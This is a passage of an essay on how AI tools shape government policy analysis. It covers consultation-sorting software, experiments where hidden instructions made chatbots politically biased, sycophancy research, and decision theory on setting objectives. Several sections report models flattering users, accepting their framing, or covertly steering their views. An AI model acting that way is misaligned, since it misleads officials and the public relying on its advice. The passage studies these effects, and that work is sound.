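The two benefits scores also come from different phases, and policy experts gave more feedback on the themes between them. For replies to one campaign, Consult's agreement with reviewers rose from 0.42–0.46 in the first phase to 0.86 in the second. This jump suggests that the scores depend heavily on how the team set up the test.

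Testing whether the list of themes is right is harder. The Incubator for AI was reassured that reviewers marked only 4.5 percent of replies, or about 3,200, as "None of the above". This suggests that the list had not missed a common topic, but not that it divided the topics well, since a list with the single theme "opinions about benefits" would also have fitted almost every reply. The team also tested whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, but left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of replies, because small changes could move them a long way in the ranking. Leaving them out was sensible, but it means the test provides little evidence about rare arguments like the resident's point about the elevator.

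In the Scottish test, reviewers marked 793 replies as "Other", while Consult marked only 47. Some of the "Other" labels the reviewers added were mistakes, or marked negative replies that fitted no theme. Others marked arguments missing from the list of themes. The reviewers later found that Consult's original long list had included most of these arguments, but they were gone by the time Consult had condensed the list and officials had edited it. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less.

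Some of the officials' edits were still useful. Consult had proposed one theme for all "protected characteristics", such as age and disability, and the officials split it into a theme for each. Makinson and colleagues explain that officials know which decisions the analysis has to inform. The reviewers also thought Consult reduced bias, because its themes came from the replies rather than from what officials expected to find.

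### When people reject the question

A consultation question frames the problem, and people often answer a different question. The Department for Work and Pensions asked what support it could offer people who would lose Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, under a stricter test. Its *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* (2025) reports that the most common theme, in about half of the answers, was a request to keep the existing criteria, although the department had not consulted on them. The department had already announced during the consultation that it would drop the change.

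Officials edited Consult's list partly to ensure that the themes were "relevant to the policy questions". On a strict view of relevance, they could have removed the most common answer. But they also kept some less common themes that they thought important, so human control of the list can narrow or widen the framing.

More than two thirds of the 47,983 responses answered questions written by campaigns rather than the government's own questions, and the department analyzed those responses separately. Its published tables show only the ten most common themes for each question. For the first four questions, between 25 and 40 percent of replies fell under "Other", which combined rarer themes with answers that did not address the question.

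### Human coders and unread comments

People who sort comments by hand also disagree with each other. In the water evaluation, two groups of experienced reviewers assigned the same themes only 55 percent of the time. This helps defend Consult against the objection that it sometimes differs from a human reviewer, since another human would too. The defense is weaker for the list of themes, because manual teams also share a list, and their disagreements arise after someone has written it. If many departments use the same tool, their lists could also become more alike, as people's metaphors did when a model supplied the ideas.

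The best argument for using AI is that officials cannot carefully read everything they receive. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Consult sorted the 50,000 water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Teams that sort responses by hand often base their list of themes on a sample. If five of 50,000 responses mention broken elevators, a random sample of 500 has about a 5 percent chance of including any of them.

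Consult uses every reply to generate themes, but it looks for common ones, so five letters about elevators are unlikely to produce a theme. An official could find them by searching the tool's dashboard, but only if they thought to search for elevators. When there are fewer replies, officials can read them all. When the government used Consult's theme-finding software on 800 responses about digital inclusion, the team identified key themes faster but still had to read every response to write the full report.

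Some evidence suggests that AI can help analysts notice more themes. Colby, Okwara and colleagues (2025) tested *PolicyPulse*, a tool that sorts online discussions, with 11 policy experts. In sessions of 10 to 15 minutes, the experts found two more themes on average with the tool than with their usual methods. The researchers also compared the tool's results with published reports, and it recovered 73 percent of the themes in one and 84 percent in another. This comparison uses the reports' categories as the standard, so it doesn't measure whether the tool can find themes missing from the reports.

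AI can also leave more time for the responses that officials choose to read closely. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review, used Consult to help sort answers to its questionnaire. Its experts read each of the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups had sent in their own format. This was reasonable because those submissions contained much more evidence, but it made an organization's argument more likely than a resident's to get an expert's full attention.

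An argument can appear in the summary and still have little effect. When the commission asked which outcome mattered most, none of the listed options concerned who owns the water companies. Among the 361 people who chose "other" and explained why, 19 percent mentioned nationalization, the most common theme. The campaign group Surfers Against Sewage later complained in its *Water Commission Final Report Analysis* (2025) that the final report kept the privatized model without properly considering the evidence on alternatives.

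Outsiders can check a summary's categories only if they can see the comments. Najera and colleagues could re-sort the food-benefit comments because the comments were on a public US government website. In October 2025 the environment minister Emma Hardy said in a parliamentary answer, *Independent Water Commission*, that it was up to the commission whether to publish the submissions it had received. Without those submissions, outsiders cannot tell whether a different list of themes would have made nationalization look more or less important.

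## Do officials adopt the model's framing, or does the model adopt theirs?

Suppose the council's head of housing and its head of public health each ask the same language model what to do about heat deaths. If officials adopt the model's framing, both would end up with roughly the model's account of the problem, whatever they thought before. If the model adopts theirs, the head of housing would get a memo about insulation, the head of public health would get one about home visits, and each would feel that their original view had been confirmed.

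If officials adopt the model's framing, switching to a model with a different slant should change their memos, and two officials who disagree should end up closer together after using the same model. If the model adopts the officials' framing, the memos should depend much more on who asked than on which model they used, and officials who disagree should stay as far apart as before or move further apart.

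### Discussing a budget with a biased model

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to play the mayor of a city. Each divided leftover funds among four areas, asked a chatbot for feedback, discussed the allocation with it and then made a final one. Everyone used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hidden instructions made it liberal for some people, conservative for others and neutral for the rest.

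People moved toward the model's political leaning, even when they belonged to the opposing party. The table shows the average change in each area's share of the budget, in percentage points.

| Area | Democrats who used the conservative model | Republicans who used the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veteran services | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

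With $100 million to divide, each group would have moved more than $8 million. Only the two largest changes in each column clearly differed from those of people who had used the neutral model.

In a separate task, the same people discussed political topics that few of them knew much about, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Among Democrats, the odds of a larger shift toward conservative views were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, such as multifamily housing, even the neutral model moved members of both parties toward liberal views. This matters for government because officials will mostly use models that nobody has told to take sides.

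The biased models used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one, such as repetition and appeals to authority, but emphasized different aspects of the budget. The conservative model's answer referred to "the safety of our citizens", and the liberal model's to "a more equitable society". An official who checked either answer for factual errors might have found none.

People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in a few of the comparisons, but they may also have differed in other ways. Fifty-four percent of the people who used a biased model noticed the bias, but noticing made no significant difference to how much they were swayed. The groups were small enough that Fisher and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit.

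A larger experiment found that a warning does help, but only partly. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss one of their economic beliefs with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists. Without a warning, agreement with the original belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people first read that the model was biased against their own party, the drop was up to 28 percent smaller, and those who got the strongest warning argued back more. A general notice that models have biases, which their developers try to correct, reduced persuasion less.

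A tenant who believes rent control is beneficial may be judging it by whether they can afford to stay in their home, while many economists judge it by its effect on the housing supply. A model that corrects the tenant's belief may therefore also change the objective by which the tenant judges the policy.

Both experiments show that people can follow a model, but the researchers had told the model to push in a certain direction. They had also fixed the question. A participant could give education more money but could not decide that the city needed a fifth category, so the budget task measured how participants weighted the four categories but no other part of the framing. Someone who has worked on a city's budget for years might also be harder to influence.

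### Writing with a biased assistant

A model can also influence people who only want help with writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favored one side, and its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

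A Cornell team including Mor Naaman, one of the same researchers, has since tested this on policy questions such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that more than 2,500 people took part, and that some got biased suggestions as they typed. After one participant wrote "In my view", for example, the assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishment.

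People who saw such suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of those who had AI support called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. The team also tried warning people before or after the task that the AI was biased, but "nothing helped", Naaman told Scientific American. A warning may help less here than in a debate, because a suggestion of half a sentence contains little for the writer to argue against.

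The suggestion about the Eighth Amendment takes a side, but it also makes the death penalty a constitutional question instead of one about deterrence, cost or wrongful convictions. A writer who rejects the conclusion may still go on to write about the constitution. This could happen because, as *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes, people who write with AI shift from recalling their own ideas to evaluating and developing the AI's. An official who starts from a model's draft of a preamble is in a similar position, because they react to the draft's problem statement.

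### Models that go along with the user

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with its user's views or assumptions. Most tests of it check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ELEPHANT, a test for cases where no correct answer exists. It includes 3,027 requests for personal advice and measures, among other things, whether the reply accepts the framing of the request.

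In one study, eight models accepted the user's framing in 90 percent of responses on average, compared with 60 percent for people who had answered the same requests. People therefore challenged the framing about four times as often. In one example, someone who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies, while a person replied that the fear was normal and useful.

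A council might ask, "How can we get more old people to use our cool rooms?" A model that adopts this framing will suggest advertising, longer hours and better signs. A colleague might ask whether the people most at risk can leave their homes.

Many requests have nothing wrong with their framing, so the human rate is not a target. The people who answered were strangers, who have less to lose by contradicting someone than a minister's adviser does. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the responses, though its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators at least 83 percent of the time. The models they tested are now old.

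Newer models still go along with their users to varying degrees. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether video games make children smarter, and added a remark that suggested one answer or the other. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

S = log₁₀(P₊ / P₋)

Here P₊ is the share of questions to which the model answers yes when the remark suggests yes, and P₋ is the same share when the remark suggests no. If these are 80 and 20 percent, S is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 4B averaged about 0.65, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged slightly below zero, meaning it leaned a little against the user. The models generally agreed more when the user sounded more certain.

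The wording of a claim can matter more than the rank of the person who makes it. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions. When the user wrote "We think the answer is [wrong answer]" and then asked what "we" think, accuracy fell from 57 to 28 percent. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. When users presented the wrong answer as their own opinion, also claiming to be experts or saying they would evaluate the response made hardly any difference.

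Part of the effect of "we" may come from the question itself, since a model that repeats X has correctly reported what the user thinks. But officials often do write "we" when they state their department's position. On these results, a minister would get no more agreement than a junior analyst who typed the same words. Policy questions may be different, though, because earlier studies of more debatable questions found that claims of authority did have an effect.

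### A first guess that comes back looking like analysis

Suppose a minister is 60 percent sure that small firms avoid AI because they lack skills, asks a model about it, and gets a well-organized page that agrees. How much more confident the minister should be depends on how often the model would have agreed with a wrong guess:

new odds = old odds × P(model agrees if the guess is right) / P(model agrees if the guess is wrong)

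Suppose a minister is 60 percent sure of a guess, which is odds of 1.5, and the model agrees with it. If the model agrees with 90 percent of correct guesses and 30 percent of wrong ones, the odds triple to 4.5, and the minister can be 82 percent sure. If it agrees with 90 percent of both, the minister should still be only 60 percent sure, even though the model's answer would look the same.

Users don't seem to make this correction well. The Transmitter describes a study published in Science in March 2026, in which people often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair" even when the models only repeated the users' own views. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, expects chatbots to help ministers challenge their officials, but warns that ministers could become too attached to superficial talking points. An official who then advises against the minister's idea has to argue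 against what appears to be independent evidence for it.

AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, published in April 2026, tested prompts of the kind that officials might write. One had a model answer emails from the offices of two German politicians about whether to regulate AI strongly. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and wanted uncertainty acknowledged. The reply to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, concluded that the evidence favored strong regulation, while the reply to Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat, concluded that it favored caution. Both replies expressed medium confidence.

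The emails named different politicians, but they also stated different worries. Esken's office said it was worried about market concentration, and Merz's about the cost of compliance. Because the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, the model could have been responding to these worries rather than to the party. AlgorithmWatch also reports that similar changes often made no difference, and that the model sometimes pointed out that the request assumed an answer. But real offices do state their worries, and a minister who received only one of these replies would not know that the model could also have produced the other.

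### What consumer chats can tell us about ministries

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), looked for undue influence in real use. The researchers, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They checked for "disempowerment potential", their term for the potential of a conversation to lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values.

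Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It arose mostly when the AI sycophantically validated what users already believed, and less often when it invented facts. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software.

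In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Developers often train models on people's preferences, so they may end up rewarding the behavior that worried the researchers. However, people who leave ratings may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues note that some users may want to defer.

These findings are weak evidence about ministries. The conversations came from consumer accounts, and the most serious cases included people whose delusions the model confirmed. If an official asked for a comparison of heat plans and got one with an unexplained ten-year time span, the classifier would probably find no problem, because it was not designed to detect missing options or hidden weights. Officials are also supposed to serve the commissioner's objectives rather than their own, so whether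 they acted on their personal values would be the wrong test. Colleagues and lawyers in a ministry may catch a mistake, but one they miss can affect millions of people who never used the model.

### Slanted advice that still brings people closer together

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured the model's slant and its effect on people in the same experiment. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. In one task, people rated a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation. For each task, people first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. By default, their first message told the chatbot which way they were leaning.

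Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62 percent supported the user's side, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together. Without the chatbot, their choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average, and the conversations reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the share of considerations supporting the user's side rose to 77 percent and the gap no longer shrank significantly.

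They think the ordinary chatbot helped because even a slanted answer contains points that the user had neglected. People became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which supports this. On tasks without one, people became more confident, but this could be because they had thought more carefully or because they had moved toward the model's view. If the heads of housing and public health agree more after using the same model, they may both have learned something or picked up the same assumptions.

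People may also value advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

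### How both could be true

Models may mostly accept the framing that users state and fill in what they leave unstated, which would explain much of this evidence. The head of housing would get the memo about hot apartments that she asked for, but it might compare insulation with air conditioners by deaths averted over ten years, although she had not mentioned a time span or said whether illness counts. She might check the rest of the memo less carefully because she would recognize the problem statement as her own.

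Several cases fit the hypothesis. ChatGPT's answer to Peter Kyle kept his assumption that small firms were slow to adopt AI and gave its own list of causes. Models also filled gaps in optimization briefs without asking for the missing information, and their answers favored some kinds of spending over others when users specified no priorities.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described using chatbots in a way that would allow him to adopt their framing and them to adopt his. According to AlgorithmWatch, he told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, in particular Claude. He gives the chatbot unstructured thoughts, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, and usually repeats this four or five times. The chatbot starts from his thoughts, but the structure it proposes may determine which of them he treats as the main problem.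 In response to a freedom of information request, his ministry said he had not used chatbots in his role as minister, so outsiders cannot check whether this happens.

The American tariffs of April 2025 might be another case. Observers worked out the formula behind them and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits. If officials did ask a chatbot, they supplied the premise that deficits need solving, and the chatbot supplied the method, along with warnings that it was too simple. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove officials asked one, and an economist could have come up with such a simple formula without AI.

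Other evidence counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. The mayors in the budget experiment had stated their allocations, and biased models still swayed them. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot had information about which way people were leaning, yet 38 percent of the considerations it raised went against those leanings. Models therefore challenge some of what users tell them, at least about which option to choose. It is less clear whether they also challenge how a user has defined the problem, and ELEPHANT suggests they seldom do.

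### An experiment with real officials

No published experiment appears to have tested whether officials adopt a model's framing. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, a registered trial planned to start in July 2026, will examine whether an AI evidence tool helps economic policymakers in Sri Lanka use research, not whether they adopt its framing. The closest evidence from professionals at work may come from the American doctors who did little to correct an algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness, but they were choosing patients, not defining a policy problem.

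Conlon and Schwardmann's design could serve as a template, because it records what people think before they talk to the model. An experiment on framing could work like this:

1. Officials read the same evidence about heat deaths. Each privately records how they would define the problem, what time span they would use and whether they would count deaths or years of life lost.
2. Each official gets a brief from an imaginary minister that settles some of these choices and leaves the others open. The researchers choose at random which ones to settle.
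3. Some officials work without AI. The others use a model with hidden default settings, which also vary at random. For example, it assumes ten years for some officials and forty for others unless they specify a time span.
4. Everyone writes a memo, and readers who don't know which version each official had record the framing choices in it.

For the time span, the model's influence would be measured as the share of memos that use forty years when the default is forty, minus the share that do so when it is ten. If the hypothesis is right, this difference should be close to zero when the brief specifies a time span and large when it does not. If officials instead follow the model in general, some should also depart from what the brief specified. If they keep to their own framing, the difference should be small whether or not the brief specifies a time span, and the choices it leaves open should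 match what they wrote down at the start.

The most informative memos would come from officials whose private answer differed from the model's default. The group without AI is necessary because people also fill gaps, as the staff at CarCorp did. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between true shares of 60 and 40 percent, the researchers would need roughly 100 officials for each default. Few ministries could spare that many at once, but a training course for government analysts might have enough participants.

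### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have written rules about both kinds of influence into documents that they use to produce some of their training data. Since 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has prohibited them from steering users toward an agenda of their own. Under the spec, steering can include selective emphasis or leaving out viewpoints. The spec also bars models from changing their position just to agree with the user. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 calls for Claude to offer balanced perspectives on contested questions, avoid flattery, and protect people's ability to reason for themselves. One stated reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society as a whole.

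These aims can conflict when a minister has already chosen a framing. The minister is entitled to decide that isolation is this summer's problem. If the model keeps bringing up housing, it could be steering the minister, but never mentioning housing could be sycophantic. The model would probably satisfy both companies' rules by raising housing once and then following the brief.

Choices that the minister leaves open are harder because the model can't stay neutral about them. Comparing the heat plans requires a time span, for example, so the model has to request one or choose one and disclose it.

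Written rules also don't guarantee the behavior they describe. When Bhalla and Gligorić told models not to be sycophantic, some became less sycophantic and others more so. Having the model work out what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite was more effective, and brought most models' sycophancy scores close to zero. That should help with a question like whether to open more cool rooms, since the model would consider both yes and no. But it would still be answering a question about cool rooms, even if the people most at risk cannot get to one.

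## Can choosing objectives be separated from optimization?

One way to stop an AI adviser from filling gaps in a minister's objectives is to specify those objectives completely. Elected officials would decide what a policy is for and how much each effect counts, and analysts or AI systems would then look for the plan that best meets those objectives. If the result was bad, it would also be clear whether to blame the objectives or the calculation.

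The idea of separating the two is much older than AI. Max Weber, in *Science as a Vocation*, a 1917 lecture in Munich, agreed with Tolstoy that science cannot tell people how to live. Scientists can tell people which means will achieve an end, what side effects those means will have, and whether a position is consistent with a person's deeper beliefs, but they cannot prove that the end is worth having. Doctors know how to prolong a dying patient's life, for example, but their duty to do so is an assumption that medical science cannot prove.

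Herbert Simon made a similar division for public administration in his 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*. He was convinced that ethical statements could be separated from factual ones, according to EBSCO's *Simon Publishes Administrative Behavior*. On this view, a decision is correct or incorrect only relative to an objective. An analyst can show that home air conditioning averts more deaths next summer than cooling centers do, but not that next summer is the right period to consider.

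Weber accepted that people might change their ends after learning about the means. Sometimes the only way to reach an end is so bad that a person must either accept it or give up the end. He thought a teacher can confront students with that choice but should not make it for them. He contrasted this with the work of a technician, who usually receives the end from someone else. An optimizer is in the technician's position because it starts with a complete objective function and has no basis for revising it.

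### Three models of advice

In 1963 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways experts and politicians can work together. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the values and experts serve them. In the technocratic model, politicians carry out what experts say the situation requires. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) summarizes the pragmatist model as one in which the two work together with neither ranking above the other.

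A decisionist council would tell its analysts to minimize deaths next summer and receive a plan for air conditioners. Engineers in a technocratic city might announce that protecting the electricity supply must take priority over everything else, which would rule out air conditioners before anyone had discussed how many deaths a reliable supply was worth. A pragmatist council might start with the same objective as the decisionist one, learn from its analysts that trees have no value under this objective, and reconsider it.

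Letting people set the objectives while AI optimizes is the decisionist model, which Habermas rejected along with the technocratic one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains that decisionists treat values as subjective, so leaders can only choose between them or add them up. Technocrats treat goals such as growth and security as necessities, so nobody debates what kind of growth or security people want. Neither model leaves room for public debate to change what people value. A resident who wants the whole budget spent on her own street might change her mind after hearing a home-care worker describe the poorest district, but a survey taken before the debate would record only her first opinion.

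Sager tested versions of the models on alcohol prevention in the Swiss cantons. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and suitable policy designs, while those where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence delivered more. The best combination overall was a dominant administration with close links to scientists. The comparison is small, since Switzerland has only 26 cantons. It also measured the quality of policies and services, whereas Habermas's main complaint was about legitimacy, and a canton could run excellent programs for objectives that its residents never discussed.

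### Finding out what matters by comparing plans

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom doubted that people could state their objectives in advance. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through* compares two methods from his 1959 article, *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. In the "root" method, officials clarify their values before analyzing policies. In the "branch" method, choosing values and analyzing policies are "closely intertwined".

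A council member may have no idea how much more a death in the poorest district should count than a death elsewhere. She may find it easier to choose between the cooling centers and the air conditioners for next summer. The two plans tie when a death in that district counts 4.3 times as much, so if she prefers the cooling centers, she is acting as if it counts at least that much. She may not have known this before she saw the plans, and she may want to reconsider once she does.

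People can also agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. Lindblom's example was the steady support in Congress for extending old-age insurance. He reported that it had been suggested that liberals wanted a stronger welfare system, while conservatives hoped unions would then demand less from private pension plans. If Congress had needed to agree on an objective function first, it might never have passed the extensions.

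In *Incrementalism*, a later assessment, Bendor concludes that Lindblom's critique of the conventional method has held up well. The business students overlooked about half of their own objectives, which is further evidence that a list written in advance will be incomplete. But they recognized many of the missing objectives on a prepared list, without comparing any business schools. Keeney's advice to think about values before options can therefore still be useful, as long as nobody treats the first list as final.

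Lindblom's method also has a drawback. He recommended comparing policies that differ only a little from the present one, because people can understand their consequences. A council that did this would compare 12 cool rooms with 14 and might never discuss trees. And if people discover their values by looking at options, whoever writes the list of options influences the values they discover. If a language model drafts three plans for cool rooms, council members can learn from them how they feel about opening hours, but not about landlords.

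### How much evidence is enough?

Even if a council had complete and settled objectives, its analysts would still have to make some value judgments. Rudner (1953) gave the classic argument for this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Many people had already pointed out that scientists use values to choose their problems. Defenders of value-free science replied that this choice comes before the science starts. Rudner thought the reply had some force, but his argument is about judgments scientists make after that point.

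Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, a the harm from accepting it if it is false, and r the harm from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting the claim has an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and rejecting it has an expected harm of pr. Accepting is therefore better when

p > a / (a + r)

In the heat example, an analyst might be 95 percent sure that the electricity grid can cope with thousands of new air conditioners. If she thinks a blackout during a heatwave would be 10 times as bad as needlessly giving up the plan, she needs to be 91 percent sure, so she will write that the grid can cope. If she thinks it would be 50 times as bad, she needs to be 98 percent sure, so she will write that the city cannot rely on the grid. The council would receive opposite advice even though the evidence and its objectives were the same.

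In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One reason is that people use the same finding for many purposes. The council and a hospital considering buying a generator may both want to know about the grid, but they have different amounts to lose, so no single threshold suits both. If the analyst reports a probability of 95 percent, each can apply its own threshold.

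Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that reporting a probability of 95 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 95 percent, which requires another judgment about whether the evidence is strong enough. His argument is not entirely convincing, because someone can be 95 percent sure of something without first accepting a theory about how sure to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts the criticism of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for advisers, partly by reconsidering the form in which they must report results. The UN's climate panel, for instance, uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66 percent and "very likely" for at least 90 percent. An adviser whose estimate wavers between 88 and 92 percent has to choose one of these terms, and may reasonably consider which mistake would do more damage.

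Calculating a probability also requires earlier judgments. Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* traces how philosophers tried to keep values out of the testing of theories and found that they could not do so completely. In earlier work, she described a study of dioxin in which different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of cancers. Any risk calculated from those counts depends on how the pathologists classified borderline cases. The council's analysts face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether heat killed an 84-year-old man with heart disease who died on a hot afternoon.

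The problem is most serious for rare disasters. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) considers how climate economists should represent an uncertain possibility of catastrophe when they advise governments. Some economists, especially Martin Weitzman, have argued that the whole analysis should be built around avoiding catastrophe. Leaving the catastrophe out because nobody can estimate its probability is also a choice, and it may affect the recommendation more than any weight the government specified.

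Douglas allows analysts to use their values to decide how much evidence to demand, but not to treat those values as evidence. An analyst may demand strong proof that the grid will hold, for example, but her dislike of air conditioners is not a reason to conclude that it will fail.

The council can also make some of these judgments itself by telling the analyst how bad a blackout would be. But it cannot do this for every borderline death or every choice of words in a 60-page report, and most of those judgments would not affect the result. When a language model writes that "the evidence suggests" a plan is safe, it has also applied some threshold for how much evidence is enough, probably one that nobody chose for the purpose.

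### Weights that depend on the question

A council might try to keep control by stating exact weights. This works only if its members have weights in mind that a questionnaire can record. Grüne-Yanoff recounts that in 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people about the same gambles in different ways and got contradictory preferences. One gamble offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. Another offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the first gamble from pairs like this, yet put a higher price on the second.

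Many psychologists conclude that people construct some preferences while answering questions about them, rather than recalling them. People can construct their weights for policy objectives in the same way. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported that people gave an objective more total weight when the researchers split it into parts. Council members weighing "health" against "cost" might give each 50 points out of 100. If the form split health into deaths, hospital admissions and lost sleep, they might give 25 points to each of these and 25 to cost. Health would then get 75 points, though no one had decided that it mattered more.

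The council member who preferred the cooling centers could also easily contradict herself. If a questionnaire asked how much more a death in the poorest district should count, she might say "twice as much", and an optimizer using that weight would select the air conditioners. Either that weight or her choice of plan could misrepresent what she really prefers. On reflection, she might decide that she had underestimated how many deaths the cooling centers would fail to prevent elsewhere, or that "twice" was just a number that sounded fair.

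Decision analysts can therefore ask people for the same weight in several ways and show them where their answers conflict. This takes time, and the later answers may still depend on how the analyst explains the conflict. But it is better than asking once, because a single answer can't reveal a conflict. Some judgments also stay the same whichever sensible question the analyst asks. For example, few council members will say that a death matters less than a night of lost sleep.

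### The Pareto front before the weights

Analysts can put off choosing weights by first finding the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

Plan D is now a scheme of warning messages, more ordinary than the earlier, imaginary plan D that won on every measure. It would prevent 5 deaths a year for 10 years, 40 percent of them in the poorest district. The council compares it with the three original plans on three objectives.

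| Plan | Deaths averted next summer | Deaths averted next summer in the poorest district | Deaths averted over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cooling centers | 6 | 4.2 | 60 |
| B: home air conditioning | 10 | 3.0 | 100 |
| C: trees | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| D: warning messages | 5 | 2.0 | 50 |

The cooling centers and the air conditioners both beat the messages in every column. Someone who cares only about these three objectives has no reason to choose D, whatever weights they use, so the analyst can drop it without consulting the council. Each of the other three plans is best in one column. Going from B to C, for example, would avert 260 more deaths over 40 years but lead to 10 more deaths next summer. A computer can report this tradeoff precisely, but it can only choose between the plans if someone supplies weights or another rule.

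This partly answers the objections. The council sees concrete plans before it commits to any weights, as Lindblom thought people needed to. It also has less need for weights that might depend on how a questionnaire is worded, because it can debate the trade-offs directly.

Analysts can treat uncertainty in a similar way. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes robust decision-making, which compares options across many scenarios and objectives to improve decisions rather than predictions. For the council, an analyst could calculate that the air conditioners would avert more deaths over 40 years only if the trees delivered less than 28 percent of their expected benefit. The council can then judge whether such a shortfall is likely. The analyst doesn't have to decide whether the evidence for the trees is strong enough, but someone still has to choose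 which scenarios to include.

Choosing the columns still frames the problem. If the analyst leaves out the poorest district, the air conditioners beat the cooling centers in both remaining columns, and A drops off the front along with D. If the analyst adds a column for cost, and the messages need only a tenth of the budget, D returns to the front. A council that saw only the finished front would not know that either change was possible.

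Adding every objective anyone can think of does not solve the problem, because the front then rules out very little. If 100 plans had random scores on unrelated objectives, on average about 5 would be on the front with two objectives, 14 with three and 44 with five. Real objectives usually overlap, so the numbers would normally be smaller, but they would still tend to rise as objectives are added. A council with 44 plans left would probably ask for a shorter list, and whoever shortened it would have to weight the objectives somehow.

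The front also depends on which options are considered. If the council could split its budget evenly between cooling centers and air conditioners, and each half produced half the benefit, the mixture would avert 8 deaths next summer, 3.6 of them in the poorest district, and 80 over 40 years. None of the four plans dominates this mixture. It might be the easiest compromise for the council to accept, but it can appear on the front only if someone thinks of mixing the plans.

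### Mapmakers and navigators

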